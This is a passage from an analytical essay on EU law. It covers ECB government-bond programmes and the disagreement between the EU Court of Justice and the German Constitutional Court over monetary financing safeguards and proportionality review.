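A state issues €10 billion of ten-year bonds, and the Eurosystem may buy at most €3.3 billion of them. At the auction, pension funds that intend to keep their bonds buy €4 billion, and banks that hope to resell to the Eurosystem buy the other €6 billion. Even if the Eurosystem buys up to the cap, the banks as a group must keep or sell elsewhere at least €2.7 billion. No bank knows in advance whether it will be left with bonds, so each must account for that risk when it bids.

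The cap is less effective when fewer bonds are for sale. If the pension funds buy €7 billion and the banks only €3 billion, the Eurosystem can buy everything the banks want to sell and stay below its limit. The German court made this point about the PSPP. The 33% limit is calculated on the whole issue, including bonds that investors are unwilling to sell, and eligible bonds from Germany, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal were at times scarce. Even with the cap, a bank may be almost certain to find a buyer when bonds are scarce, though it has no guarantee.

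A larger holding would also give the Eurosystem power over what happens if the state cannot pay. Since 2013, euro states have included collective action clauses in new bonds with more than a year to run. These clauses let a majority of holders agree to a debt cut that binds the rest. Under the standard clause, holders of two-thirds of an issue can agree to this in writing, which in this example means holders of about €6.67 billion of the bonds.

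| Eurosystem holding | Held by others | Can the others approve a debt cut alone? |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €8 billion | Yes, even if holders of €1.33 billion refuse |
| €3.3 billion | €6.7 billion | Yes, but only if almost all of them agree |
| €4 billion | €6 billion | No, the Eurosystem can block it |

If the Eurosystem held €4 billion, voting for the cut would mean voluntarily giving up money that a government owed it, which is difficult to distinguish from financing that government. Voting against it would block a settlement that the other creditors wanted. The ECB's representative told the German court in 2016 that the bank would not approve a debt cut, so a holding above one-third would in practice block a written agreement. *Gauweiler* does not cover this situation, because the EU court accepted only the risk of a cut that the other creditors decide on.

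The 33% cap is therefore only just low enough to stop the Eurosystem from defeating a proposal alone. If the Eurosystem holds €3.3 billion of a €10 billion issue and does not agree to the proposal, it can be defeated with the support of other holders who own slightly more than €33 million, or about a third of one percent of the issue.

### Safeguards that the German court could not check

In May 2020, the German judges declared the PSPP decisions ultra vires because the ECB had not shown that it weighed their side effects. In the same judgment, they returned to Article 123 and found no manifest breach of its ban on monetary financing, but they thought the EU court had made several safeguards largely ineffective.

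They called the EU court's position on announcements contradictory. In *Gauweiler* the court relied on the ECB's promise not to announce the volume of purchases, but in *Weiss* it held that announcing the monthly volume made the programme more effective. The Federal Constitutional Court calculated how much an attentive investor could deduce about the purchases. German bonds made up 23.7% of purchases up to the end of 2018, and the Eurosystem bought about €11.37 billion of them a month when the programme's total monthly purchases were €60 billion. Anyone could also work out from the published rules which bonds were eligible.

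The blackout period received the harshest criticism. Nobody outside the Eurosystem knew how long it was, so no court could judge whether it was long enough for a market price to form, or whether the central banks observed it. The ECB had offered the EU court more information, but the court chose not to ask for it. The German judges agreed that publishing the period in advance could defeat its purpose, but they saw no reason to keep it secret afterwards. They learned at their hearing that traders already assumed it lasted five to fourteen days and had adjusted to that.

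The ECB had also sold only a few PSPP bonds before they matured, for technical reasons such as staying within the purchase limits. When bonds matured, it used the proceeds to buy new ones. If it continued to do so indefinitely, the German court said, it would become a permanent source of finance for the member states, and part of their debt would no longer depend on investors' opinion of them. Experts at the hearing repeatedly said that the ECB needed an exit strategy with criteria for ending the programme, but the ECB's decisions did not include one.

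The German court nevertheless rejected this part of the challenge, because it overturns an EU act only for a manifest breach and because no single safeguard decides the matter. It gave most weight to the limits that still worked. The central banks bought bonds according to the capital key, which the ECB could not use to favour struggling governments. The 33% cap left a "safety margin" that prevented the Eurosystem from dominating the market. The issuers had adequate ratings, the ECB limited the volume in advance and published only totals, and it had to stop buying bonds and start selling them once the inflation target no longer required the purchases. The court even accepted that the long holding periods made sense for the time being, since selling bonds would have withdrawn the money that the programme was supposed to add.

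This conclusion is generous after such severe criticism. The court said it could not review the blackout period, but then found it reasonable to assume that the central banks had observed it, based on the ECB's word and expert statements at the hearing. It also counted the duty to sell as a safeguard, although the ECB had no plan for selling. The cap and the capital key support the result more strongly because they are numerical rules that limit the ECB's choice, and outsiders can at least partly check them against published totals. The ECB had already loosened both in its pandemic programme.

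### What the ECB changed in the PEPP

On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic reached Europe, ECB President Christine Lagarde told journalists that the bank was "not here to close spreads", the gaps between euro states' bond yields. Six days later the ECB announced the PEPP. It raised the programme's ceiling from €750 billion to €1,350 billion in June and €1,850 billion in December, and had bought about €1.7 trillion of assets when it ended net purchases in March 2022.

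Under the PEPP, the ECB kept the secondary-market rule, announced a ceiling on purchases and made the programme temporary and tied to the pandemic. It did not apply the PSPP's 33% limits to its PEPP holdings. The capital key guided the total stock of public-sector bonds, so the central banks could temporarily buy more of some countries' bonds and fewer of others'. They could also buy bonds with as little as 70 days left to run, whereas the PSPP required at least a year.

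The ECB also waived its credit-quality requirement for Greek government bonds. Under the PSPP, a state rated too low could qualify only while in an assistance programme, and Greece had left its programme in 2018. In the PSPP judgment, published less than two months after the waiver, the German judges wrote that lowering the criteria below Credit Quality Step 3 would no longer meet the required standard.

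According to an analysis that Sciarra quotes, the rules were loosened because the Eurosystem would otherwise have run out of bonds it could buy. According to the same analysis, the change made the Eurosystem a more important creditor of governments and increased the legal risk. Avoiding a shortage of bonds is a weak defence under Article 123. The cap is supposed to stop purchases when the Eurosystem's share becomes too large, so the ECB cannot justify removing it by saying that it was close to the limit.

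Flexible purchases have a legal advantage, because investors find it harder to predict whether the central banks will buy a particular bond when the banks can shift their buying between countries and over time. But the same flexibility lets the ECB direct support to the governments under most pressure, which weakens the protection for governments' incentive to keep sound budgets. Supporters of the PEPP can reply that it responded to a pandemic that no government had caused by overspending, and that states could not count on such help in ordinary years. That argument was strongest in the spring of 2020 and became weaker as the programme continued. Neither court has decided the point, and the German judges dismissed the PEPP challenges in November 2026 as insufficiently argued.

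### The Transmission Protection Instrument

On 21 July 2022, the ECB raised interest rates for the first time in eleven years and announced the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI). Higher rates threatened to push up yields much more in some states than in others. Under the TPI, the Eurosystem can buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing conditions have worsened in a way its economic fundamentals do not justify.

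The TPI resembles OMT more than the PSPP. It is selective, it has no volume limit set in advance, and the ECB accepts the same treatment as other creditors. Unlike OMT, it does not require a state to have an ESM assistance programme. The ECB considers whether the state complies with the EU's budget rules, has no severe economic imbalances, has sustainable public debt, and follows sound economic policies in line with its EU commitments.

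| | OMT (2012) | PSPP (2015) | PEPP (2020) | TPI (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No limit set in advance | Announced monthly amounts for the wider programme | Announced ceiling, finally €1,850 billion | No limit set in advance |
| Cap per issue | None announced | 33% | PSPP cap does not apply | None announced |
| Choice of states | States in an assistance programme | Capital key | Capital key as a guide | States with unjustified rises in borrowing costs |
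| Check on the state | Reform programme and market access | Minimum rating, with an exception for programme states | Minimum rating, with a waiver for Greece | Four criteria on budgets and economic policy |
| Remaining maturity | One to three years | One to almost 31 years | 70 days to almost 31 years | One to ten years |

The most important change from OMT is that the TPI does not require a state to be in an assistance programme. In *Gauweiler* the EU court relied on the requirement of full compliance with a reform programme to conclude that purchases would not tempt a state to neglect its budget. Under the TPI, the ECB takes account of assessments by the European Commission and other bodies but decides for itself whether a state qualifies. This avoids some of the involvement in reform programmes that had troubled Advocate General Cruz Villalón, but it gives a court less outside evidence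 that the state is under real pressure to control its deficit. The ECB's wide discretion helps its legal case, because neither investors nor governments can be certain that it will buy a state's bonds.

The ECB bought nothing under the TPI from 2022 to 2024, even when French yields rose relative to German ones after President Emmanuel Macron called an early election in June 2024. The TPI may still have been unused in November 2026, when Bentzien gave current holdings for the PEPP and the older asset purchase programme but mentioned none for the TPI. However, his article was about the PEPP ruling and did not claim to list every programme.

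## How closely does the EU Court of Justice check the ECB's judgment?

A bond programme that counts as monetary policy must still be proportionate to its aim. According to *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* (2020), an article on the German PSPP judgment, the EU court first decides whether the ECB has the power to adopt a measure, and then whether the bank used that power proportionately. A measure that failed only the second test would be unlawful but not ultra vires. The German court, by contrast, uses proportionality to help decide where the ECB's power ends.

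Whether bond purchases are suitable and necessary depends on economic forecasts, which judges are poorly placed to make. The EU court therefore overturns the ECB's judgment only if it is plainly wrong or not supported by reasons, a standard called manifest-error review. A judge who doubts the ECB's forecast must still accept it if a careful expert could have made it.

### What the court requires in return for discretion

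In *Gauweiler*, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the ECB broad discretion because a bond programme involves technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. But the ECB must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, and give adequate reasons for its decision.

These duties go back to a customs case, *Technische Universität München* (1991). A Munich university had imported an electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The European Commission refused because a group of experts had advised that a European firm made an equivalent instrument. The court declared the refusal invalid because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the sciences involved, the university had no chance to put its case, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. The judges did not need to know which microscope was better to see that the Commission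 had not investigated properly.

The university knew what it needed the microscope for, so it could point out what the Commission had missed. An ECB bond programme affects everyone in the euro area, but the bank does not have to hear any of them before it acts. Judges reviewing such a programme therefore rely more on the bank's own account of the facts.

In *ECB v Credit lyonnais* (2023), a banking supervision case, the EU Court of Justice set out how judges check the ECB's evidence. They ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion the ECB drew. The ECB's statement of reasons need not cover every point of fact and law, and judges may read it in context.

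### How the court reviewed OMT

The court acknowledged that it could normally check reasons only in a formally adopted decision, and OMT did not yet have one. But it accepted the press release and the draft legal acts as a sufficient basis for review, and also relied on explanations the ECB gave during the case. Hofmann (2015), in *Gauweiler and OMT*, argues that an announcement should meet the same legal standards as a formal measure, and reads the judgment as confirming this. Otherwise a central bank could move markets with a statement and avoid review by never putting it into legal form.

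On suitability, the court found no manifest error in the ECB's view that fear of a euro break-up was blocking the transmission of monetary policy in some states. It reasoned that bond purchases were likely to reduce that fear and with it the extra interest investors demanded. It added that nobody in the case had challenged the ECB's claim that the announcement alone had been enough to restore transmission.

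The German court had pointed out that others disputed the diagnosis. The EU court replied that questions of monetary policy are usually controversial, so the ECB need only use its expertise and technical means "with all care and accuracy". Under this standard, courts check how the ECB reached its conclusion and largely leave the bank to judge whether the conclusion is correct. But the judgment does not cite any study or internal estimate of how much of the yields came from fear of a break-up. The judges relied mainly on the bank's own explanation to infer that it had been careful.

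On necessity, the court asked only whether OMT went "manifestly beyond" what the aim required. It relied largely on the bank's promise to buy no more than necessary and the narrow range of bonds that qualified, limits it had also cited in its analysis of budget incentives. It added that concentrating on the affected states kept the programme smaller. It also noted that the bank would make a detailed assessment before using OMT and had not used it in more than two years. The judges discussed only one milder alternative, a volume limit fixed in advance, which they thought would probably make OMT less effective.

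Some of this evidence is weak. A promise to buy only what is necessary does not show that any purchases are necessary, and the court did not ask whether the ECB could have restored the transmission of its monetary policy in other ways, such as by lending more to banks. The two years without purchases are better evidence of restraint, but the ECB could not have relied on them when it announced the programme.

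The court dealt with the balance of advantages and disadvantages in one sentence. It said that the ECB had "weighed up the various interests in play" and so prevented manifestly disproportionate disadvantages. It did not name the interests or cite a document in which the bank had weighed them. It discussed possible losses and governments' budget incentives elsewhere in the judgment, but only to decide whether OMT amounted to monetary financing.

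### What changed in *Weiss*

Judges had more material to examine when they reviewed the PSPP. *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet* (2018) pointed out that the ECB had formally adopted this programme, unlike OMT. The ECB gave its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a legal act.

In those recitals, which the Court of Justice quoted, the ECB explained that most measures of actual and expected inflation had drifted towards historical lows, and that falling oil prices might feed into wages and other prices. It had little room left to cut rates, and it judged that buying private assets had helped, but not enough. The recitals also tied the end of purchases to a sustained adjustment in the path of inflation.

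The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide whether the ECB could define its own target. The treaty requires price stability but gives no figure, and the ECB had chosen inflation below, but close to, 2% over the medium term. The court found no manifest error in that choice. This was reasonable, since central banks commonly define price stability as a small positive rate of inflation. But a bank that may set its own target also affects how long its purchases remain necessary.

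The judges accepted that the purchases were suitable for raising inflation and that the ECB's other instruments could not counter the risk of deflation, a general fall in prices. They also saw no sign that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well. They compared the PSPP with alternatives more directly than they had with OMT, but still relied on the ECB's view of what the alternatives could achieve.

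The court again accepted that the ECB had weighed the interests involved, and the disadvantage the court discussed was the risk of losses for the central banks. The recitals describe the programme as "proportionate" and explain its expected benefits, but they do not weigh any costs against them. Egidy (2021), in *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making*, explains that the German court later objected to this gap. It found that the ECB had failed to substantiate its balancing, so it considered itself unable to review whether the PSPP was proportionate in substance.

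Critics fault the court for ignoring the programme's actual effects. A defender can reply that judges should assess a decision by what the decision-makers could have known at the time. That principle is sound, but the court did not follow it consistently. In *Gauweiler*, it treated the ECB's later decision not to use OMT as a point in the bank's favour.

### The arguments for and against deference

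Judges have no staff who can rebuild a model of the euro area economy, and the economists who might advise them disagree. *Outright Monetary Transactions and the stability mandate of the ECB* (2016), a case note on *Gauweiler*, cites research on both sides of the dispute over OMT. De Grauwe and Ji found that economic fundamentals, such as a state's debt relative to its output, could not explain a considerable part of the surge in yields. Giordano, Pericoli and Tommasino argued that the Greek crisis had made investors more sensitive to fundamentals in other states, which suggests that the market was correcting an earlier mistake. If a court chose between these views, its choice would bind the ECB even if later research supported the other view.

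Timing also gives the court a reason for caution. It decided *Gauweiler* 33 months after the ECB announced OMT, and *Weiss* 45 months after the ECB adopted the PSPP. By then investors, banks and governments had made plans that relied on the programmes. If the court had struck down the PSPP, the central banks might have had to sell a very large stock of bonds, and yields could have jumped in the states with the most debt. A ruling against OMT could have revived the fear that the announcement had calmed.

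But this is a better argument for a cautious remedy than for light review, because the EU court can declare an act invalid and keep its effects in place until the institution replaces it. The case note goes further and argues that the court would have exceeded its own authority by striking down a measure that had proved essential to preserving the Union. If judges accepted that reasoning, they would check the ECB least on its most far-reaching decisions, where a legal limit matters most.

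The main argument against deference is that an expert body that judges its own limits can widen them. In its PSPP judgment, the German Constitutional Court held that combining broad discretion with limited review "paves the way for a continual erosion of Member State competences" (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2020). This can happen even if the ECB acts in good faith, because its staff naturally look for ways to use the bank's tools on the problems they face, and each programme that survives review becomes a precedent for the next.

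Light review can also miss errors that build up across several steps. Suppose the ECB's case for a programme depends on four judgments: what the problem is, whether purchases would help, whether milder tools would fail, and whether the drawbacks are acceptable. If each judgment has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four are right is about 24% (0.7⁴). A court that checks only whether each judgment is plainly wrong would approve all four, even though at least one is probably wrong.

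Economists can estimate better than judges how far €60 billion of monthly purchases will raise inflation and how much savers will lose through lower returns, so judges have good reason to defer to the ECB's forecasts. But economists are not trained to decide how much savers should lose for the sake of higher inflation, so their expertise is a poor reason to defer on that question. The EU court nevertheless gave the ECB at least as much freedom there as on the forecasts. It could have accepted the bank's estimates and still required it to show in writing which costs it had considered and why it thought them acceptable.

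### Where checking ends: *ECB v Crédit lyonnais*

The court drew the limit most clearly in a dispute about the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, roughly its loans and other assets. If the ratio is low, fairly small losses could wipe out the bank's capital. French banks must transfer part of certain regulated savings deposits to the Caisse des dépôts et consignations (CDC), a public financial institution, and their claims on the CDC for this money count as exposures. EU rules allowed the ECB, which supervises large banks, to let a bank leave these claims out.

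The effect can be large. A hypothetical bank with €5 billion of capital and €125 billion of exposures, including €25 billion owed by the CDC, has a leverage ratio of 4%. The ratio rises to 5% if the bank may exclude all its CDC exposures, and to about 4.6% if it may exclude only 66% of them.

In 2019 the ECB let the Crédit agricole group exclude all of these exposures, except at one subsidiary, Crédit lyonnais, which could exclude only 66%. The ECB considered the overall risk low, but it worried about the delay between savers withdrawing their money and the CDC repaying the bank. If savers withdrew 30% of the deposits in less than five days, Crédit lyonnais would have to find €5.4 billion and might have to sell assets quickly at a loss.

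Crédit lyonnais challenged the decision before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and won in 2021. The General Court thought that savers regarded these accounts as a safe investment in a crisis, partly because the French state guaranteed them. It also found that the ECB had based its scenario on bank runs involving deposits too different from these accounts.

The ECB appealed. On 4 May 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the General Court's judgment and dismissed the bank's action, so the ECB's decision stood. It held that the General Court had exceeded the scope of judicial review by substituting its own assessment of the risk for the ECB's. The General Court had reached its own view from the same facts, without finding them inaccurate or incomplete or showing that the ECB's view was manifestly wrong.

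The higher court then examined the evidence itself. Crédit lyonnais had shown that deposits in some of these accounts tended to rise during past crises. The judges accepted this but thought savers might still move their money to a bank they considered safer. Because the ECB was assessing events that might never happen, it could use any scenario that was "not implausible" in light of the available information, without having to find a past crisis with the same features.

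The difference between checking the ECB's judgment and substituting the court's own is narrower than the ruling suggests. To decide whether the evidence can support the ECB's conclusion, judges have to form some view of how strong that evidence is. The General Court could reasonably have believed that it was only checking. After this ruling, a challenger has to show that the ECB's conclusion is untenable, not just that another conclusion is more convincing.

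The judges cited *Weiss* for the standard they applied, so the same basic test covers supervision and monetary policy. They have not decided whether the ECB could justify a bond programme with a deflation scenario that is only "not implausible". Such a lenient standard makes sense when a supervisor asks one bank to hold a little more capital against a rare disaster, but it would be much harder to defend for bond purchases worth trillions of euros that affect the whole economy.

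### What kind of error would fail?

The ECB had already lost an earlier round of the same dispute. In 2016 it refused to let Crédit agricole exclude any of its CDC exposures, and in 2018 the General Court annulled that refusal in a ruling that, according to Retail Banker International, covered six French lenders. A&O Shearman's *Litigation on prudential treatment of French regulated saving accounts* reports that the court found an error of law, because the ECB's reasoning in effect ruled out every application under a provision that allowed exemptions. The court also found that the ECB had made a manifest error in assessing liquidity risk and had breached its duty of good administration.

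This suggests how challengers might succeed against a bond programme. Suppose the ECB decides to buy bonds because it forecasts inflation of 0.8%, well below its target.

| What the challengers prove | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Other respected economists forecast 1.6% | The decision stands, because experts may disagree |
| The ECB used out-of-date energy prices, and the current ones put inflation at target | The decision fails, because it rests on wrong facts |
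| ECB staff warned that banks would not lend more, and the Governing Council never considered the warning | The decision may fail for lack of care |
| The ECB's own model shows no effect on inflation, and it has no other evidence | The decision fails, because the evidence cannot support the conclusion |
| The ECB doubled the purchases and neither the decision nor its context explains why | The decision fails for lack of reasons |

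In most of these examples the challengers would need to know what happened inside the ECB, but the Governing Council meets in confidence. An EU court can ask the bank for documents, but in *Weiss* the Court of Justice did not take up the ECB's offer of more information about the blackout period. How much the duty of care constrains the ECB therefore depends on how willing judges are to examine its files.

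The EU's judges appear never to have struck down a monetary policy measure for manifest error. The ECB may have won *Gauweiler* and *Weiss* because its staff did careful work, and two major cases are too few to prove that the standard doesn't constrain it. But judges also have less to check a decision against in monetary policy than in banking supervision. In 2018 the General Court could compare the ECB's refusal to grant an exemption with a detailed provision that set three conditions for one. For a bond programme, judges have a treaty that requires price stability without defining it, and the ECB's own forecast.

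## Why did the German court require the ECB to weigh side effects?

The German Federal Constitutional Court thought that light review of the ECB's aims and forecasts left the bank's mandate without an effective limit. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the court held that a bond programme with significant economic effects is lawful only if the ECB identifies those effects and weighs them against its monetary aim. The court found no sign that the ECB had done this for the PSPP, which had grown to more than €2 trillion, and declared the PSPP decisions ultra vires. This required the court to depart from the EU court's ruling in *Weiss*, which would normally have bound it.

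### Why the court turned to proportionality

When the German court referred the case to the EU court in 2017, it argued that the PSPP's economic effects were so foreseeable and so large that they outweighed the programme's monetary character (Böttner 2021, *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court*). The EU court answered that foreseeable effects do not turn monetary policy into economic policy. In 2020 the German court relied on the same effects, but mainly as part of the proportionality test.

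The German court started from the EU court's own view that the treaties do not completely separate monetary and economic policy. Because this leaves the limits of the ECB's power unclear, a bond programme must be proportionate. The German judges took this requirement to mean that courts may interpret the ECB's power broadly if they compensate by carefully checking how much its measures affect matters left to the member states. In *Weiss*, they said, the EU court had interpreted the power broadly but left out the careful check, and the only disadvantage it had examined was the risk of losses on the bonds. In their view, this approach allowed the ECB to choose any tool it considered suitable, even if the benefits were slim and the "collateral damage" was high.

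The German court thought the ECB's independence made this problem worse. Voters can remove a government that stretches its powers, but they can't remove the ECB's leaders. The court concluded that judges must interpret the ECB's mandate narrowly and fully review whether the bank keeps to it.

The German judges also accused the EU court of inconsistency, because it looks at real effects in almost every other area of law. It can find a neutrally worded rule discriminatory if the rule disadvantages one group in practice, and it requires a government that restricts imports to support the restriction with statistics or other evidence. In a case about a German church welfare organisation, it had held that legal criteria lose their force if the organisation bound by them can decide for itself, in cases of doubt, whether it meets them.

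This accusation is weaker than it looks, because the Federal Constitutional Court also cited a long line of cases in which the EU court paid little or no attention to whether a measure's disadvantages were excessive, and conceded that broad discretion with limited review might be normal in other areas of EU law. The EU court had therefore not invented a lenient test for the ECB. The German judges argued more convincingly that a lenient test does more harm when courts use it to decide how far an independent body's power extends.

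### The effects on the court's list

The court named these effects of the PSPP and added that there were others:

- Governments borrow on considerably better terms, so they may postpone reforms and efforts to reduce their deficits.
- Commercial banks pass large quantities of government bonds, some of them risky, to the central banks. This improves the commercial banks' finances and credit ratings.
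- Savers risk considerable losses, and private pension schemes earn less.
- Property prices rise, especially for homes in large cities, which affects both tenants and owners. Property and stock markets may form bubbles.
- Firms that are not economically viable survive because credit is cheap.
- The central banks may become dependent on the politics of the member states, because they can no longer end the programme without endangering the currency union.

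The judges did not say how much any of these effects should count. They held only that the ECB must not ignore them completely.

They also held that the duty to weigh side effects becomes stricter as a programme grows and continues. For example, suppose a pension fund owns €100 million of bonds that pay 4% a year, and a tenth of them mature each year. If the ECB's purchases push the return on new bonds down to 3%, the fund's yearly income is €100,000 lower once it has replaced the first tenth. After five years the shortfall is €500,000 a year. The fund would lose little income if the programme lasted a few months, but a programme that lasts for years could force it to pay smaller pensions.

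The volume of purchases matters because a larger stock of bonds is harder for the central banks to sell without disturbing the market. The court also feared "monetary dominance", by which it meant that the ECB would in effect determine national budget policy. It concluded that a programme could be lawful when it began and become disproportionate later, so the ECB could not rely on a single assessment from 2015.

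The judges therefore looked in the original decision, the later amendments and the September 2019 decision to resume net purchases for evidence that the ECB had weighed the side effects. They found assertions that inflation was still below target and that no milder means were available, but no forecast of the programme's economic effects and no explanation of why those effects were acceptable.

### What the court left undecided

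The court held that nobody could yet judge whether the PSPP's benefits justified its side effects, because the ECB had not supplied a reasoned assessment. It therefore did not find the programme itself disproportionate. It accepted that the ECB could aim for inflation just under 2% and could legally buy bonds for this purpose. It doubted whether the purchases worked, partly because interest rates had stayed low for so long, but it followed the EU court in treating them as suitable. The court stressed in its press release that the decision did not concern measures taken in the coronavirus crisis.

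The ruling was therefore about a missing explanation. In Egidy's terms, the German court imposed a duty to tell, which requires a public body to explain its decision, but not a duty to show, which requires it to open its files. She finds no precedent for this outcome in German law. A German authority that gives too little justification for a decision may add to its reasons while the case is being heard, and the court strikes down a law if parliament fails to give reasons that the constitution requires. The ECB was not a party to the German case. It answered 43 written questions before the oral hearing but did not take the opportunity to answer the judges in person there. According to Egidy, however, neither the 2017 reference nor the oral argument suggested that the case would depend on balancing.

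She also disputes the claim that nothing in the ECB's public statements suggested it had weighed side effects. The published account of the Governing Council's January 2015 meeting compares buying bonds with waiting. Some members wanted to keep government bond purchases for emergencies, because they did not think the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The Council discussed the risks to financial stability and the danger that governments would put off reforms, and concluded that other authorities should deal with both. Two months later the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, acknowledged to a European Parliament committee that low rates affected savers, and called monetary policy a "very delicate balancing act".

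These records show that the court went too far when it found no sign that the Council had weighed the side effects. But they do not fully meet the court's demand either. The Council knew about some of the side effects and left other authorities to deal with them, but the records do not show why it thought the expected rise in inflation justified them.

EU law may not even have required the ECB to publish such an explanation. The treaties oblige EU institutions to state the reasons for their acts, but *Discours de la méthode* (2020), a commentary by a German lawyer, objects that the German court never discussed whether those reasons must include a full weighing of all effects. The omission matters because the court's whole finding against the ECB depended on what was missing from the ECB's documents.

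If *Discours de la méthode* is right that this question was open, the German judges should at least have answered it before calling the ECB's decisions ultra vires.

### Does proportionality decide whether a power exists?

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, conferral sets the limits of the EU's powers and proportionality governs only how the EU uses them. *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* criticises the German court for merging the two into a "competence balance". Under that approach, the ECB has the power to act only if the balance tips towards monetary policy rather than economic policy.

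On this view, the same monthly purchases could fall within the ECB's power one year and outside it the next because house prices had risen. The member states would then regain a power whenever the EU used it disproportionately, even though monetary policy for the euro belongs exclusively to the EU.

The article illustrates the distinction with EU legislation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a goal and leaves the states to choose the means. If the EU adopts a regulation where a directive would have been enough, the regulation is disproportionate and therefore unlawful, but the EU still had the power to legislate. The distinction matters because the German court claims the right to disregard EU acts that are ultra vires, not all unlawful ones. If every disproportionate act is also ultra vires, the court can review the legality of EU acts much more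 broadly.

The law often makes a power depend on a procedure. Police officers who search a house without a warrant, for example, act without authority even if a judge would have granted one. This partly answers another criticism, that it is strange for better reasons to bring an ultra vires programme back within the ECB's powers. The comparison is imperfect, because a warrant issued afterwards does not normally make the search lawful, whereas the German court was willing to accept an explanation from the ECB five years after the programme began.

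The court's defenders can argue that a measure's effects are evidence of whether it is monetary or economic policy. If a programme barely raises inflation but saves governments enormous sums, judges have reason to suspect that it is really economic policy. This is a good argument for examining the effects on government budgets, but it does not explain why the court included effects on tenants and savers, whose losses do not suggest that the ECB was secretly trying to finance governments. The treaty's wording supports the critics on this point, and the court would have had a stronger case if it had listed only effects that help distinguish monetary from economic policy.

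### Can savers' losses count against price stability?

Weighing two interests makes sense only if either could prevail. Egidy argues that at the ECB no other interest can prevail over price stability, because the treaty puts price stability first. The ECB therefore may not leave inflation too low to protect savers. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, may decide how to trade stable prices against employment, because its statute does not rank them.

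She thinks the ECB can still consider side effects when it chooses between measures that all promote price stability. Suppose inflation is 0.8%. A large programme would raise it to 1.8% but do serious economic damage, while a smaller one would raise it to 1.3% and do almost none. She would allow the ECB to choose the smaller programme, because it still moves inflation in the right direction, but not to do nothing, except in extreme circumstances.

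The German court's standard fits this ranking if it only requires the ECB to consider side effects when deciding a programme's size, length and design. But the judges also said that these effects can make a programme disproportionate as a whole. If such a programme were the only way to restore price stability, the ECB would have to give up its primary objective for interests that the treaty ranks lower.

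That conflict is sharpest when prices are falling. It is less clear when inflation is, say, 1.5%, because the ECB itself chose the target of just under 2%. Giving price stability priority does not necessarily mean that the ECB must accept any side effect to raise inflation by the last few tenths of a percentage point.

Egidy also cites a 1989 decision by the German court itself. Germany's 1981 federal budget exceeded the constitutional limit on borrowing, and the legislature relied on an exception for serious economic disturbances. The court checked whether there was such a disturbance and whether the legislature could have responded differently. It refused to weigh the extra debt against economic stability, because budget policy involves too many competing interests for a test designed mainly to protect individual rights. She thinks the same reasoning applies to monetary policy.

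Judges arguably have more reason to be strict with the ECB than with a parliament, because voters cannot replace the bank's Governing Council. But voters cannot replace the judges either, so this argument supports requiring better reasons from the ECB more than it supports letting a court decide how much savers should lose.

Egidy proposes that judges instead ask whether a more limited monetary measure could have achieved the aim. The ECB would then have to increase its purchases step by step and monitor the results. German courts usually learn little from this question because they compare only measures that work equally well, and two monetary measures are almost never equally effective. The EU court's version of the test is more flexible, although in *Weiss* it largely accepted the ECB's own answer.

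### Was the list one-sided?

Almost everything on the court's list is a harm or a risk. The list includes savers who earn less but not workers who keep their jobs because firms can borrow cheaply. Egidy notes that the court left out possible employment benefits in countries such as Italy and Spain, although the ECB must act for the whole euro area. A 2020 article in Agenda Pública, a Spanish public affairs publication, adds that unemployment had been falling across Europe until the pandemic and had reached record lows in Germany. It argues that German savers would probably have been worse off if the ECB had done less.

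Some of the harms are also uncertain. The judges wrote that sharp rises in property prices might already be close to a bubble and that their hearing had confirmed this. They did not say where the bubble might be or what data they had used, and the ECB's economists had not found one. On unviable firms, Agenda Pública cites Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, who said that unprofitable businesses had not become systematically more common in recent years. She was not neutral, as an ECB official, but the court did not address the dispute.

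Egidy would exclude effects that are too remote or whose cause is in doubt. She would leave governments and financial regulators to deal with many of the others, for instance through rules on mortgage lending or insolvency.

The court framed its test in a way that encourages a one-sided answer. The test weighs a programme's economic effects against its monetary aim, so it has no obvious place for good economic effects. A fair assessment would have to count effects on jobs as well as on savings, even though neither is part of the ECB's primary objective. The court was giving examples of what the ECB should have considered, though, and the ECB was free to add benefits or to explain that a supposed harm did not exist.

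### Does weighing make the ECB more political?

If the ECB must decide whether more jobs in Spain justify lower returns for savers in Germany, it is making the kind of choice that democracies usually leave to elected politicians. The court wanted to keep the ECB out of economic policy, but its critics can say that the court told the bank to weigh economic trade-offs as a finance ministry would.

The best reply is that the ECB makes such choices anyway. The volume of bonds it buys affects how much savers lose, whether or not it mentions them. If it gives written reasons, parliaments and the public can see and criticise the choice. The Federal Constitutional Court added that a loosely limited mandate itself threatens the ECB's independence, because governments and other interested parties will press the ECB to use any freedom that judges give it.

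Its main argument, however, was that even a narrow mandate does not limit how far a central bank can go unless courts weigh side effects. Suppose that €2 trillion of purchases would raise inflation by 0.5 percentage points, €4 trillion by 0.6 and €8 trillion by 0.65. Each increase has the same lawful aim, uses the same lawful tool and raises inflation a little more. A court that asks only whether a smaller programme would work equally well will approve every increase, because the smaller programme always achieves slightly less. To find that the last 0.05 points are not worth another €4 trillion of purchases, the court must weigh the benefits against the side effects.

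Safeguards against monetary financing would stop the purchases at some point, but the ECB writes many of these limits itself and relaxed several for the PEPP. The EU court could also find the largest programme manifestly disproportionate, but it would have to examine the side effects, which it hardly did in *Weiss*. The German court was therefore right that some weighing is necessary, but that doesn't mean judges should examine the weighing strictly. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's PSPP Judgment* (2020) argues that the intensity of review should depend on the type of act, with more deference for general measures that involve discretion. The PSPP was a general measure of this kind.

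### The PSPP under both standards

The two courts examined the same programme and agreed on much of it. They disagreed mainly over what the ECB had to show about the programme's side effects.

| Question | Manifest-error review in *Weiss* | The German court's standard |
|---|---|---|
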